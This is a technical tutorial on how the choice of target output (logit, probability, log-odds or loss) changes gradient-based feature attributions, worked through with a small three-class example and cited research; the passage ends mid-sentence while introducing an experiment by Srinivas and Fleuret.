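# Choosing the output to explain in gradient-based feature attribution, for classifiers and sequence models

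## What a gradient attribution explains

Gradient-based feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a neural network. They give every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a score for its effect on the network's output. They compute these scores from gradients, the rates at which an output changes as the inputs change. Developers use the methods to debug models and to extract rules from them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also gives the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as interchangeable names for the scores.

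Every gradient attribution score refers to a single number, called the target. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so someone has to pick one, or combine several, before computing the gradient. People often leave this choice to their software, even though it can change the scores a good deal.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

A classifier usually ends in two steps. The network computes one unnormalised score per class, the logit, written z, which can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, written p. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentiated logits:

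p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Here c is the class in question and k runs over all the classes. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of each class depends on the logits of all the classes.

The running example is a model small enough to work out by hand. It has three classes (cat, dog and car) and three input features (fur, whiskers and background), all equal to 1 in the image under study. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, with no constant term.

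| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight of whiskers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of background | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

The cat logit is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Exponentiating the cat, dog and car logits (4, 3 and 1) gives about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 77.4, so the probability of cat is 54.6 / 77.4 = 0.705. The prediction is cat, with dog second and car far behind. To keep the arithmetic easy, whiskers count only toward the cat logit.

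The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, here about −0.349. The cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train most classifiers, is minus the log-probability of the correct class. If the correct class is cat, the loss is about 0.349, and it would shrink towards zero as the probability of cat approached 1.

### The gradient of one number

The gradient of a number is the list of its derivatives with respect to each input feature, so it has as many entries as the input. In a linear model, the gradients of the three logits are the columns of weights, which are (3, 1, 0) for cat, (3, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1) for car. A single list of three scores can't represent all nine entries, so the user has to choose one class, or a combination of classes, to explain.

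Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe attribution for a network that maps N input features to C outputs. The user picks one output neuron, and the method returns N numbers, the contribution of each feature to that neuron. For classification, they note, the usual choice is the neuron of the correct class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead illustrated their method with the highest-scoring class. The two choices differ only when the model is wrong, which is often when people want an explanation.

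*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these gradients from the ones used in training. Attribution differentiates an output with respect to the input and leaves the network's weights unchanged, while training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and then adjusts them.

In code, one argument and one line of the model can determine which output is explained. A worked example in *Integrated Gradients*, from the PyTorch attribution library Captum, uses a model with 10 classes, and the user passes the index 5 to select the class. The model's last line applies a softmax, so the attribution explains that class's probability. Without the softmax, the same call would explain the class's logit.

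### The main methods

In the formulas below, S is the target, whichever number the user has chosen, and xᵢ is the i-th input feature.

Saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, is the size of the gradient at the actual input:

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the target a lot. Taking the absolute value removes the information about whether the pixel counts for or against the class, so Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) is stricter and classifies plain gradients as measures of local sensitivity, which people call attributions only out of habit.

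Gradient times input keeps the sign and also takes account of how much of the feature is present:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how it differs from saliency. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts invested. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, which are the amounts each investment would contribute to the capital.

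Saliency and gradient times input are called point-gradient methods because they use only the gradient at the actual input. They go wrong where the target has gone flat, a condition called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x zero attribution, even though x alone produced the rise in f.

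Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, the baseline x′, to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so x gets an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the target. By completeness, the attributions always sum to S(x) − S(x′), the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore explains a difference, and the choice of baseline is a separate question.

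In a two-feature check from Captum, the function is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the change of 1, as they should. Because a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, the computed sum is off by about 0.00001 here. Captum reports this gap as the convergence delta.

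Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, took a cheaper route to the same sum. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and then needs only one backward pass. In its simpler version, the Rescale rule, the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ

where mᵢ comes from the ordinary chain rule with one replacement. At each nonlinearity f, the average slope between the two runs, (f(u) − f(u′)) / (u − u′), takes the place of the derivative f′(u), with u and u′ the values that enter f in the two runs. The paper's example is a single ReLU that switches on when x passes 10. At x = 10.1 its output is 0.1. Gradient times input credits x with 10.1 and charges the remaining −10 to the constant term, while DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 credits x with 0.1. The shortcut has limits: Ancona and colleagues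 show that DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts at the output. The relevance of the target neuron is its own value, and the method shares this value out backwards, layer by layer. Neuron i gets a share from each neuron j above it, in proportion to what i fed into j on the forward pass:

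Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here a is a neuron's activation, w is the weight of a connection, and h runs over all the neurons that feed j. The relevances in every layer, down to the pixels, sum to the target. Practical versions add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with this rule, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input whenever all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. LRP handles one class at a time, and *What is relevant in a text document?* describes a separate redistribution for each possible target class.

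Grad-CAM scores regions of an image where the other methods score pixels. A convolutional network computes many feature maps, each a grid of activations from one filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the target with respect to each map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer, average it over the grid to get a weight wₖ, and combine the maps:

ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

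The ReLU keeps only the regions that contribute positively to the target. The result is coarse (a 14 × 14 grid for VGG, a standard image network), so users enlarge it to overlay it on the picture.

None of these formulas specifies S, and the papers behind them define it differently. Simonyan and colleagues use the unnormalised class score. Selvaraju and colleagues do too, but add that any differentiable activation would work, including words of an image caption. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability but not a logit. Bach and colleagues assume a real-valued output that is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. Nielsen and colleagues allow either a logit or a softmax probability in the same formulas, and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the class logit throughout.

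Two heatmaps of the same image can therefore disagree because they use different methods or because they explain different targets. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids confusing the two by requiring every method within a group of experiments to explain the same function of the input. One group uses log-odds as its target and another uses a logit. Because these scales differ, the paper compares feature rankings only within a group.

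### Language models as classifiers

All of this also applies to language models. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Predicting the next token is therefore a classification with one class per vocabulary token, often tens of thousands in total, and a model that generates twenty tokens performs twenty classifications in a row.

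A token is a discrete symbol that cannot be changed by a small amount, so the methods differentiate with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. This gives a vector of derivatives for each token. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) reduces this vector to one score, either by adding up the absolute values of its entries or by taking its dot product with the embedding. The dot product is the text version of gradient times input.

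### Three readings of "why cat?"

Someone who asks why the small model predicted cat may want to know only why the cat score is high. The target is then the cat logit, 4, which the dog and car scores don't affect.

If the question is instead why cat is probable, the target is the probability, 0.705, or its logarithm. Evidence about dogs and cars then matters too, because a probability can rise when the logits of other classes fall. When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to represent a class, they maximised its logit because an image can reach a high probability by suppressing the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

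A person who asks why a classifier labeled a furry animal "cat" perhaps most likely means "why cat and not dog?" *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) uses "contrastive" for explanations of why one event occurred rather than another. A natural target here is the cat logit minus the dog logit, 4 − 3 = 1.

Deleting features shows that these questions have different answers. Setting the background to 0 leaves the cat logit at 4 and its lead over dog at 1, but raises the probability of cat from 0.705 to 0.721 because the car logit drops. Setting the fur to 0 instead lowers the cat logit from 4 to 1 and the probability from 0.705 to 0.422. The lead over dog stays at 1, so fur accounts for most of the cat logit but none of that lead.

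With more classes, there are more contrasts to choose from. Yin and Neubig gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Without a contrast, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, which helps explain why a verb in "-ing" follows but explains little else. The explanation highlighted "dog" when they contrasted "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they contrasted it with "walking".

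## How the softmax and the loss change the gradient

In the three-class model, fur contributes 3 of the 4 points in the cat logit and whiskers contribute 1. If the target is instead the probability of cat, whiskers score almost three times as high as fur for the same model and image. The order reverses because the gradient of a softmax probability combines the gradients of all the logits.

### The gradient of a log-probability

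The algebra is simplest for the logarithm of the probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for class c gives

log p(c) = z(c) − log Σₖ exp(z(k))

Write ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to the input features. The first term contributes ∇z(c), the gradient of the class's own logit. For the second term, the chain rule gives

∇ log Σₖ exp(z(k)) = Σₖ exp(z(k)) ∇z(k) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)) = Σₖ p(k) ∇z(k)

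Each logit's gradient appears here multiplied by the probability of its class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average of all the logit gradients. Putting the two terms together:

∇ log p(c) = ∇z(c) − Σₖ p(k) ∇z(k)

So a feature gets a positive score only if it raises the logit of class c by more than it raises the logits on average. That average includes class c, which makes up most of it when the model is confident in c.

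For cat, the calculation runs as follows (with unrounded probabilities):

- Fur raises the cat and dog logits by 3 each and the car logit by 0. The weighted average is 2.895, so fur scores 3 − 2.895 = 0.105.
- Whiskers raise only the cat logit, by 1. The average is 0.705, so whiskers score 1 − 0.705 = 0.295.
- The background raises only the car logit, by 1. The average is 0.035, so the background scores 0 − 0.035 = −0.035.

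The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so the gradient of the probability itself is ∇p = p ∇ log p. Multiplying the three scores by p = 0.705 gives 0.074, 0.208 and −0.025. These are also the gradient times input scores, because all three features equal 1.

You can check such a gradient by changing the input slightly. With whiskers at 1.01 the probability of cat is 0.70746, and with whiskers at 0.99 it is 0.70330. The difference divided by 0.02 is 0.208, which matches the gradient. Xin's PyTorch forum thread, *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, concerns a case where such a check seemed to disagree with the computed gradients. The reply recommends a two-sided difference like this one, in double precision. The function's curvature distorts the estimate if the change is too large, and rounding error distorts it if the change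 is too small.

The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 whatever the input, so for any feature their gradients add up to zero. Fur scores 0.074 for the probability of cat, 0.027 for dog and −0.102 for car, which add up to zero apart from rounding. More fur makes cat and dog more probable and car less probable.

### Four targets with the same map

The log-odds of a class, log(p / (1 − p)), can also be written as log p − log(1 − p). Differentiating gives

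∇ log-odds = ∇p / p + ∇p / (1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p)) = ∇ log p / (1 − p)

If c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, so its gradient is −∇ log p. All four gradients are therefore multiples of one another. For cat they are:

| Target | Multiple of ∇ log p | Fur | Whiskers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1 | 0.105 | 0.295 | −0.035 |
| Probability | p = 0.705 | 0.074 | 0.208 | −0.025 |
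| Log-odds | 1 / (1 − p) = 3.394 | 0.358 | 1.000 | −0.119 |
| Loss, with cat as the label | −1 | −0.105 | −0.295 | 0.035 |
| Logit | none | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At a given input, p is a fixed number that multiplies every feature's score equally. In the first four rows, the whiskers score is about 2.8 times the fur score, and the background has the opposite sign to both. A heatmap that rescales the scores to fill its colour range would look the same for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds. With the loss, the colours for positive and negative scores would swap.

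The logit is the exception, because its gradient lacks the weighted average and rescaling cannot add it. However, a binary classifier often has a single output z and computes the probability with a sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The log-odds are then exactly z, so the logit gives the same map as the others, including the probability, up to scale.

These equivalences hold for point-gradient methods, which use the gradient at a single input. Integrated Gradients combines gradients along a path of inputs. Because p changes along the path, the multiples vary and the maps can differ in more than scale.

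### Why whiskers overtake fur

Fur has the largest weight in the cat logit, but it has the same weight in the dog logit. A little more fur raises both logits equally, which leaves the ratio of cat to dog probability unchanged. Only the car probability falls, and it is just 3.5% to begin with, so fur scores 3 × 0.035 = 0.105. Whiskers raise the cat logit relative to both other classes, which together hold 29.5% of the probability, so they score 1 × 0.295 = 0.295. The background has no effect on the cat logit, but it gets a small negative score because it raises the car logit.

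Deleting the features gives a different order, with fur mattering slightly more than whiskers. The probability of cat falls to 0.422 without fur and to 0.468 without whiskers. The order differs because deletion is a large change. Removing the fur lowers the cat logit to 1, the same as the car logit, so cat and car become equally probable. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this because it depends on the probabilities at that image, where the probability of car is small.

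The gradient ranking shows which small change to this image would change the probability most, so fur could rank low even if the model needs it.

### Saturation

The multiples in the table do little harm when p is 0.705. They do more as the model becomes certain. To see this, multiply every weight in the three-class model by the same constant. All the logits stretch together, so the prediction is always cat, but the softmax exponentiates the differences between them and the probability of cat approaches 1. The whiskers scores are then:

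| Weights multiplied by | Probability of cat | Logit | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 1 | 1 | 0.295 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 2 | 2 | 0.242 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 10 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 20 | 20 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000004 |

The scores in the last two columns collapse because they contain the factor 1 − p, the probability left for the other classes, which shrinks as the weights grow. In the last column the score rises a little at first because the growth in the weights outweighs the drop in 1 − p. The gradient of the log-odds doesn't contain this factor, so for whiskers it grows in step with the weights, like that of the logit.

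The gradient of the probability also approaches 0 when p is close to 0. It equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. In the model with weights multiplied by 10, the probability of the car is about 10⁻¹³. The gradient of its log-probability is about (−30, −10, 10) for fur, whiskers and background, while the gradient of its probability is about ten trillion times smaller.

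Training tends to push classifiers toward this state. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that if a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any constant above 1 reduces its cross-entropy loss. The theorem leaves out weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that works against this growth in the logits.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) met the same problem while testing how well classifiers withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. A standard attack finds these changes by following the gradient of the loss. On one classifier of small photographs, the gradient was zero in almost every entry, so the attack failed and the classifier seemed robust. Croce and Hein then divided the classifier's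 logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change its decisions. This restored the gradient, and the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

Dividing the logits is less suitable for an explanation because it changes the features' relative scores as well as the map's scale. In the three-class model, the ratio of the fur score to the whiskers score is 0.36 with the original weights, 0.054 with doubled weights and 0.00014 with weights five times as large. As the model grows more confident, nearly all of the remaining probability goes to the dog class, and fur, which doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, nearly disappears from the map. Dividing the logits would bring fur back, but the map would then explain a less confident model than the one that made the prediction. Using the log-odds removes only the common factor and doesn't change the model.

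The log-odds are not guaranteed to have a usable gradient, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on the length of their gradient with respect to the logits in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For V classes, the length is always between √(1 + 1/(V − 1)) and √2, however confident the model is. With three classes, the range is 1.22 to 1.41, and the length in the cat example is 1.34. The bounds for the gradient of the loss are the same but multiplied by 1 − p, so that gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1.

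But these limits apply only to gradients with respect to the logits. For anything earlier in the network, the chain rule also multiplies by the derivatives of the logits, and Yu and colleagues note that a lower limit there would need a further assumption. If the network is flat before the logits, as in the ReLU example in the previous section, every target has a zero gradient, so changing the output doesn't help.

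### When the size of the gradient matters

The common factor usually makes no difference for a single heatmap, because plotting software tends to rescale each map to its own largest value, and the ranking of features within one input doesn't depend on scale. The factor matters when someone combines maps of different inputs.

Suppose a developer averages loss gradients over two images, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.999 for the other. The factor 1 − p is 0.4 for the first and 0.001 for the second. If the log-odds gradients are equally large, the first image counts 400 times as much in the average. This may be fine for a developer interested in the model's uncertain predictions, but it's misleading for one who wants to know which features the model generally relies on.

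Some attribution methods also average gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies to produce a cleaner map. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the log-probability as the target for both plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The log-odds would have given the same map with plain gradients, but possibly a different one with SmoothGrad, because p varies from copy to copy and the log-probability gives more weight to copies where the noise has made the model less certain.

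Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that this weighting can matter in practice, although they study a different task. They trace a language model's answers back to its training documents, so they differentiate with respect to the model's weights rather than its input. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each fact, and tested whether attribution methods could find those documents. The usual methods average over all the tokens in a document. The fine-tuned model often confidently predicts the tokens that state the fact, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the cross-entropy gradient.

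Replacing cross-entropy with the negative log-odds removed the factor 1 − p from every token's gradient. In one example, this raised a correct document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. On a separate benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the documents ranked highest by TRAK, an existing attribution method, and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, factual accuracy fell by 40% when the method used the negative log-odds, compared with 8% for the original method.

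The algebra also applies to input attribution because it concerns only the step from the logits to the loss. But for a single prediction, the factor is the same for every input feature, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking or bring the same improvement. A similar improvement is plausible only when a user combines many predictions of varying confidence.

Scale also matters when researchers measure how much an intervention changes the output. In activation patching, they replace some of a model's internal values with values from a run on another input and record the effect. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases the log-probability by only 0.01. The log-odds increase by 9.2, which better reflects how far the logits had to move.

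Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same complaint about probabilities: the effect of a change in a logit depends on where the probability started. Adding 2 to a logit takes a class from 27% to 73%, but takes one that is already at 98.2% only to 99.8%. They also warn that the log-probability of a name can rise because its own logit went up or because its rivals' logits went down, and you can't tell which from the log-probability alone. The same is true of the gradient. In the cat example, the positive score for fur comes entirely from its effect on the car logit.

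Probabilities have an advantage over logits for comparing models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that the absolute scale of logits often differs between models, whereas probabilities always run from 0 to 1. The paper uses both measures. Logits can reveal a component that pushes an answer below the average, which is hard to see in probabilities because the softmax turns both values into numbers near zero.

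### Rounding errors

A very small gradient would be harmless if computers calculated it exactly, since the user could simply scale it up. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard software gets it wrong in a way that scaling can't repair. Their analysis uses the logit margin

m = z(c) − log Σₖ≠c exp(z(k))

which is another way to write the log-odds of class c. The probability of the class is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). When m is large, exp(−m) is tiny, and a computer that adds it to 1 gets exactly 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class c should be p − 1, a small negative number, but it comes out as zero.

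This happens above a margin of about 16.6 in single precision and 36.7 in double precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the limit is only about 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.996. That probability isn't unusual.

The gradients for the other logits don't have this problem, because the software computes them without adding anything to 1. They stay accurate until the margin reaches about 88. Between the earlier limit and about 88, the loss gradient therefore includes the terms for all the rival classes but is missing the term for the chosen class.

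In the three-class model with weights multiplied by 20, the margin is 20, which is over the limit for single precision. With cat as the label, the correct loss gradient is about −4 × 10⁻⁸ for whiskers and practically zero for fur. In single precision, the cat term rounds to zero, leaving the dog term as the only significant one. Whiskers don't affect the dog logit, so they score zero. Fur has a weight of 60 in the dog logit, so it scores about +1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The heatmap would highlight fur, which should be blank, and omit whiskers, the only feature that should appear, and the user would get no warning of the error.

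The softmax alone has the same fault, so choosing the probability as the target doesn't avoid it. Barron and colleagues compute the margin first, leaving the largest logit out of the sum, and never add 1 to exp(−m) directly. They studied training and say that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. A user who wants the log-odds can calculate m from the logits with the formula above, which avoids the division by zero in log(p / (1 − p)) when p has rounded to 1.

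### The loss as a target

The loss is a convenient target because the training code already computes it. To describe its gradient in full, let y be the label written as a list, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is then

∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − y(k)

If the label is cat, this gives −0.295 for the cat logit, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for car. Multiplying each value by the gradient of its logit and adding the products gives the scores in the loss row of the earlier table.

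Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, write the input gradient of the loss in the same form, as minus the gradient of the true class's logit plus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. They call the map from the logit "Vanilla Grad" and the map from the loss "Loss Grad", and point out that Loss Grad also contains information about the other classes. They plotted both maps for an image classifier with ordinary training and for one trained to resist adversarial attacks. With either target, people found the maps easier to interpret for the attack-resistant classifier.

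The sign needs attention. A feature that supports the correct class lowers the loss and gets a negative score. Since L = −log p, the probability is p = exp(−L), and so

∇p = −p ∇L

The minus sign is easy to lose when converting between the two. In a heatmap with separate colours for positive and negative scores, losing it swaps evidence for the class with evidence against it. The result is worse in Grad-CAM, because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero. If Grad-CAM is applied to the loss without changing the sign, it shows only the regions that count against the correct class.

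Some definitions avoid the issue by discarding signs. *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021) defines a saliency map as the absolute value of the loss gradient. When the label is the class of interest, the result matches the saliency map for the probability, apart from scale. The paper also notes that such maps suffer from vanishing gradients.

#### The true label and the predicted label

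A loss needs a label, and on a misclassified input there are two candidates. Suppose the furry animal in the running example is really a dog, so that the model's answer is wrong. The loss gradients are:

| Label used in the loss | Loss | Fur | Whiskers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (true) | 1.349 | −0.105 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| Cat (predicted) | 0.349 | −0.105 | −0.295 | 0.035 |

When the loss is computed with the true label, whiskers have a large positive score, meaning they raise the loss. They are the main reason the model missed the dog. With the predicted label, their score is negative because they support the model's answer. The first row is useful for finding the cause of the error, and the second for finding why the model answered "cat". The absolute values are in the same order in both rows, so a saliency map without signs would make the two look like the same explanation.

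The same split exists for logits. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses the true class for its image-classification maps, while the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses the predicted one. In deployment, the predicted class may be the only option because the inputs are unlabelled. Code that still needs a loss often uses the predicted class as the label, which makes the loss the negative log-probability of that class.

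#### Confident predictions and soft labels

When the model assigns high probability to the correct class, p(k) − y(k) is close to zero for every class and the loss gradient nearly vanishes. This is useful in training, because such an example leaves little to correct, but awkward in an explanation, because these are the predictions for which the model has the clearest evidence. If the loss uses the true label, its gradient is large when the model is confidently wrong, so a collection of raw loss maps emphasizes errors.

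Batching can also change the gradient's scale. Many training scripts average the loss over a batch of inputs, which divides each input's gradient by the batch size. An image in a batch of 32 then gets scores 1/32 as large as it would alone, although its map looks the same.

Some training losses depend on the log-probabilities of several classes. This happens when developers soften the labels, for instance by giving the correct class 0.9 and sharing the remaining 0.1 among the others. The derivative for each logit is still p(k) − y(k). With labels of 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and car, the scores in the running example are 0.045 for fur, −0.195 for whiskers and −0.015 for background. The scores for fur and background have changed sign relative to the ordinary loss. The model gives the car 3.5%, less than the 5% in the label, so a feature that makes the car more probable now lowers the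 loss. To explain the cat prediction, it is better to compute −log p for cat separately than to use the training loss.

### Before or after the softmax

The argument for using the probability, or its logarithm, is that a classifier's answer depends on how the classes compare, while a logit scores only one class. A class's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise more. It can also contain a term shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect any probability. The gradient after the softmax accounts for the comparison by subtracting the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients.

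*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues that Grad-CAM should explain the probability rather than the logit, though it acknowledges that most methods of this kind use logits. Its reason is that logit maps can highlight regions that belong to other classes. The paper proves that a Grad-CAM map for a probability combines the logit maps of all the classes, subtracting the maps of the other classes from that of the chosen one.

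The result follows from the same algebra, which holds for the gradient with respect to any layer. If wₖ(c) is the weight that Grad-CAM gives to feature map k when the target is the logit of class c, the weight for the probability is

p(c) · (wₖ(c) − Σⱼ p(j) wₖ(j))

where j runs over the classes. A feature map that responds to fur would get a high weight for the cat logit and a low one for the probability, because most of its weight also appears in the dog's map.

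Using the log-softmax as the target, a common suggestion for avoiding saturation, should change Grad-CAM very little. The logarithm replaces the factor p(c) in the gradient with 1, which increases every Grad-CAM weight by the same proportion. The ReLU preserves positive multiples, so the heatmap is the same after rescaling. When the model is confident, p(c) is close to 1 and even the scale barely changes. The logarithm does help when the chosen class has a very low probability. To counter saturation at high confidence, the user has to remove the factor 1 − p(c), for example by using the log-odds as the target.

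There is also some evidence against post-softmax targets. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which proposes a way to combine the gradients of all the logits, reports in a footnote that the gradients of the softmax outputs "initially looked promising" but didn't lead to good methods in its experiments. This is weak evidence because the footnote gives no figures or explanation.

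Small gradients alone probably don't explain that failure, because rescaling the map fixes them unless they have rounded to zero. The maps may also leave out too much. When one rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability, the post-softmax gradient reflects only what separates the chosen class from that rival. If the chosen class is cat and the rival is dog, the map would highlight the cat's whiskers and leave its fur blank. This correctly shows why the classifier chose cat over dog, but a person who expected to see the whole animal highlighted could easily think the map was bad.

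## Why equal predictions can have different logit attributions

A softmax classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same term to every logit doesn't change the predictions. If that term varies with the input, however, it changes the gradient of each logit. Two classifiers can therefore give every image the same probabilities and still have very different logit heatmaps.

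### Adding the same function to every logit

Take any differentiable function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit, so that z′(c) = z(c) + g(x). The new probability of class c is

p′(c) = exp(z(c) + g(x)) / Σₖ exp(z(k) + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) exp(z(c)) / (exp(g(x)) Σₖ exp(z(k))) = p(c)

The factor exp(g(x)) cancels because it is the same for every class. The name for this property is shift invariance, and it holds even if g varies from input to input. The gradient of the logit, however, becomes

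∇z′(c) = ∇z(c) + ∇g(x)

The gradient of the log-probability stays the same because it equals the logit's gradient minus a weighted average of all the logit gradients, and the ∇g added to both terms cancels. The gradients of the probability, the log-odds and the loss don't change either.

In the three-class model, let g be 5 times the background feature:

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
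| Logits of cat, dog and car | 4, 3, 1 | 9, 8, 6 |
| Probability of cat | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 5) |
| Gradient of the cat log-probability | (0.105, 0.295, −0.035) | (0.105, 0.295, −0.035) |

The background is now the highest-scoring feature for the cat logit, although its only effect on the probability of cat is to lower it slightly. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, 3, 1 and 5, if the baseline sets all the features to 0. They add up to 9, the altered cat logit, so completeness holds and the convergence delta doesn't reveal the problem. Deleting the background wouldn't reveal it either to a user who watched only the logit, which falls from 9 to 4. However, the probability of cat rises to 0.721, as it does in the original model.

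With the right g, the cat logit can have any map at a given image. Adding (mᵢ − ∂z(cat)/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ to every logit gives feature i a score of mᵢ. The difference between the cat map and the dog map doesn't change, because g adds the same amount to both.

### Logits as a model of the images

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) concluded from this algebra that a single logit's gradient may be uninformative about how a classifier tells the classes apart. They then had to explain why the logit maps of ordinary classifiers often highlight sensible parts of an image.

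Their explanation treats the logits as a model of the images themselves. Suppose exp(z(c)) / Z is the joint probability density of an image and its label c, where the constant Z makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives the ordinary softmax as the probability of each label for a given image. Every softmax classifier therefore contains an implicit density model, even if nobody trained it to model images. If all classes are equally common, ∇z(c) is the gradient of the log-density of images of class c, so it gives the direction in which the image would become more typical of the class.

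Write d(x) for the density of an image regardless of its label. The definitions imply that

∇z(c) = ∇ log p(c) + ∇ log d(x)

For fur in the cat logit, this is 3 = 0.105 + 2.895. Only 0.105 of the score concerns the choice of cat over the other classes, and the remaining 2.895 reflects how typical furry images are in general. Adding g to every logit changes d(x) but not the classification.

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that logit maps look sensible when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained an 18-layer ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained three more versions with an extra term in the loss:

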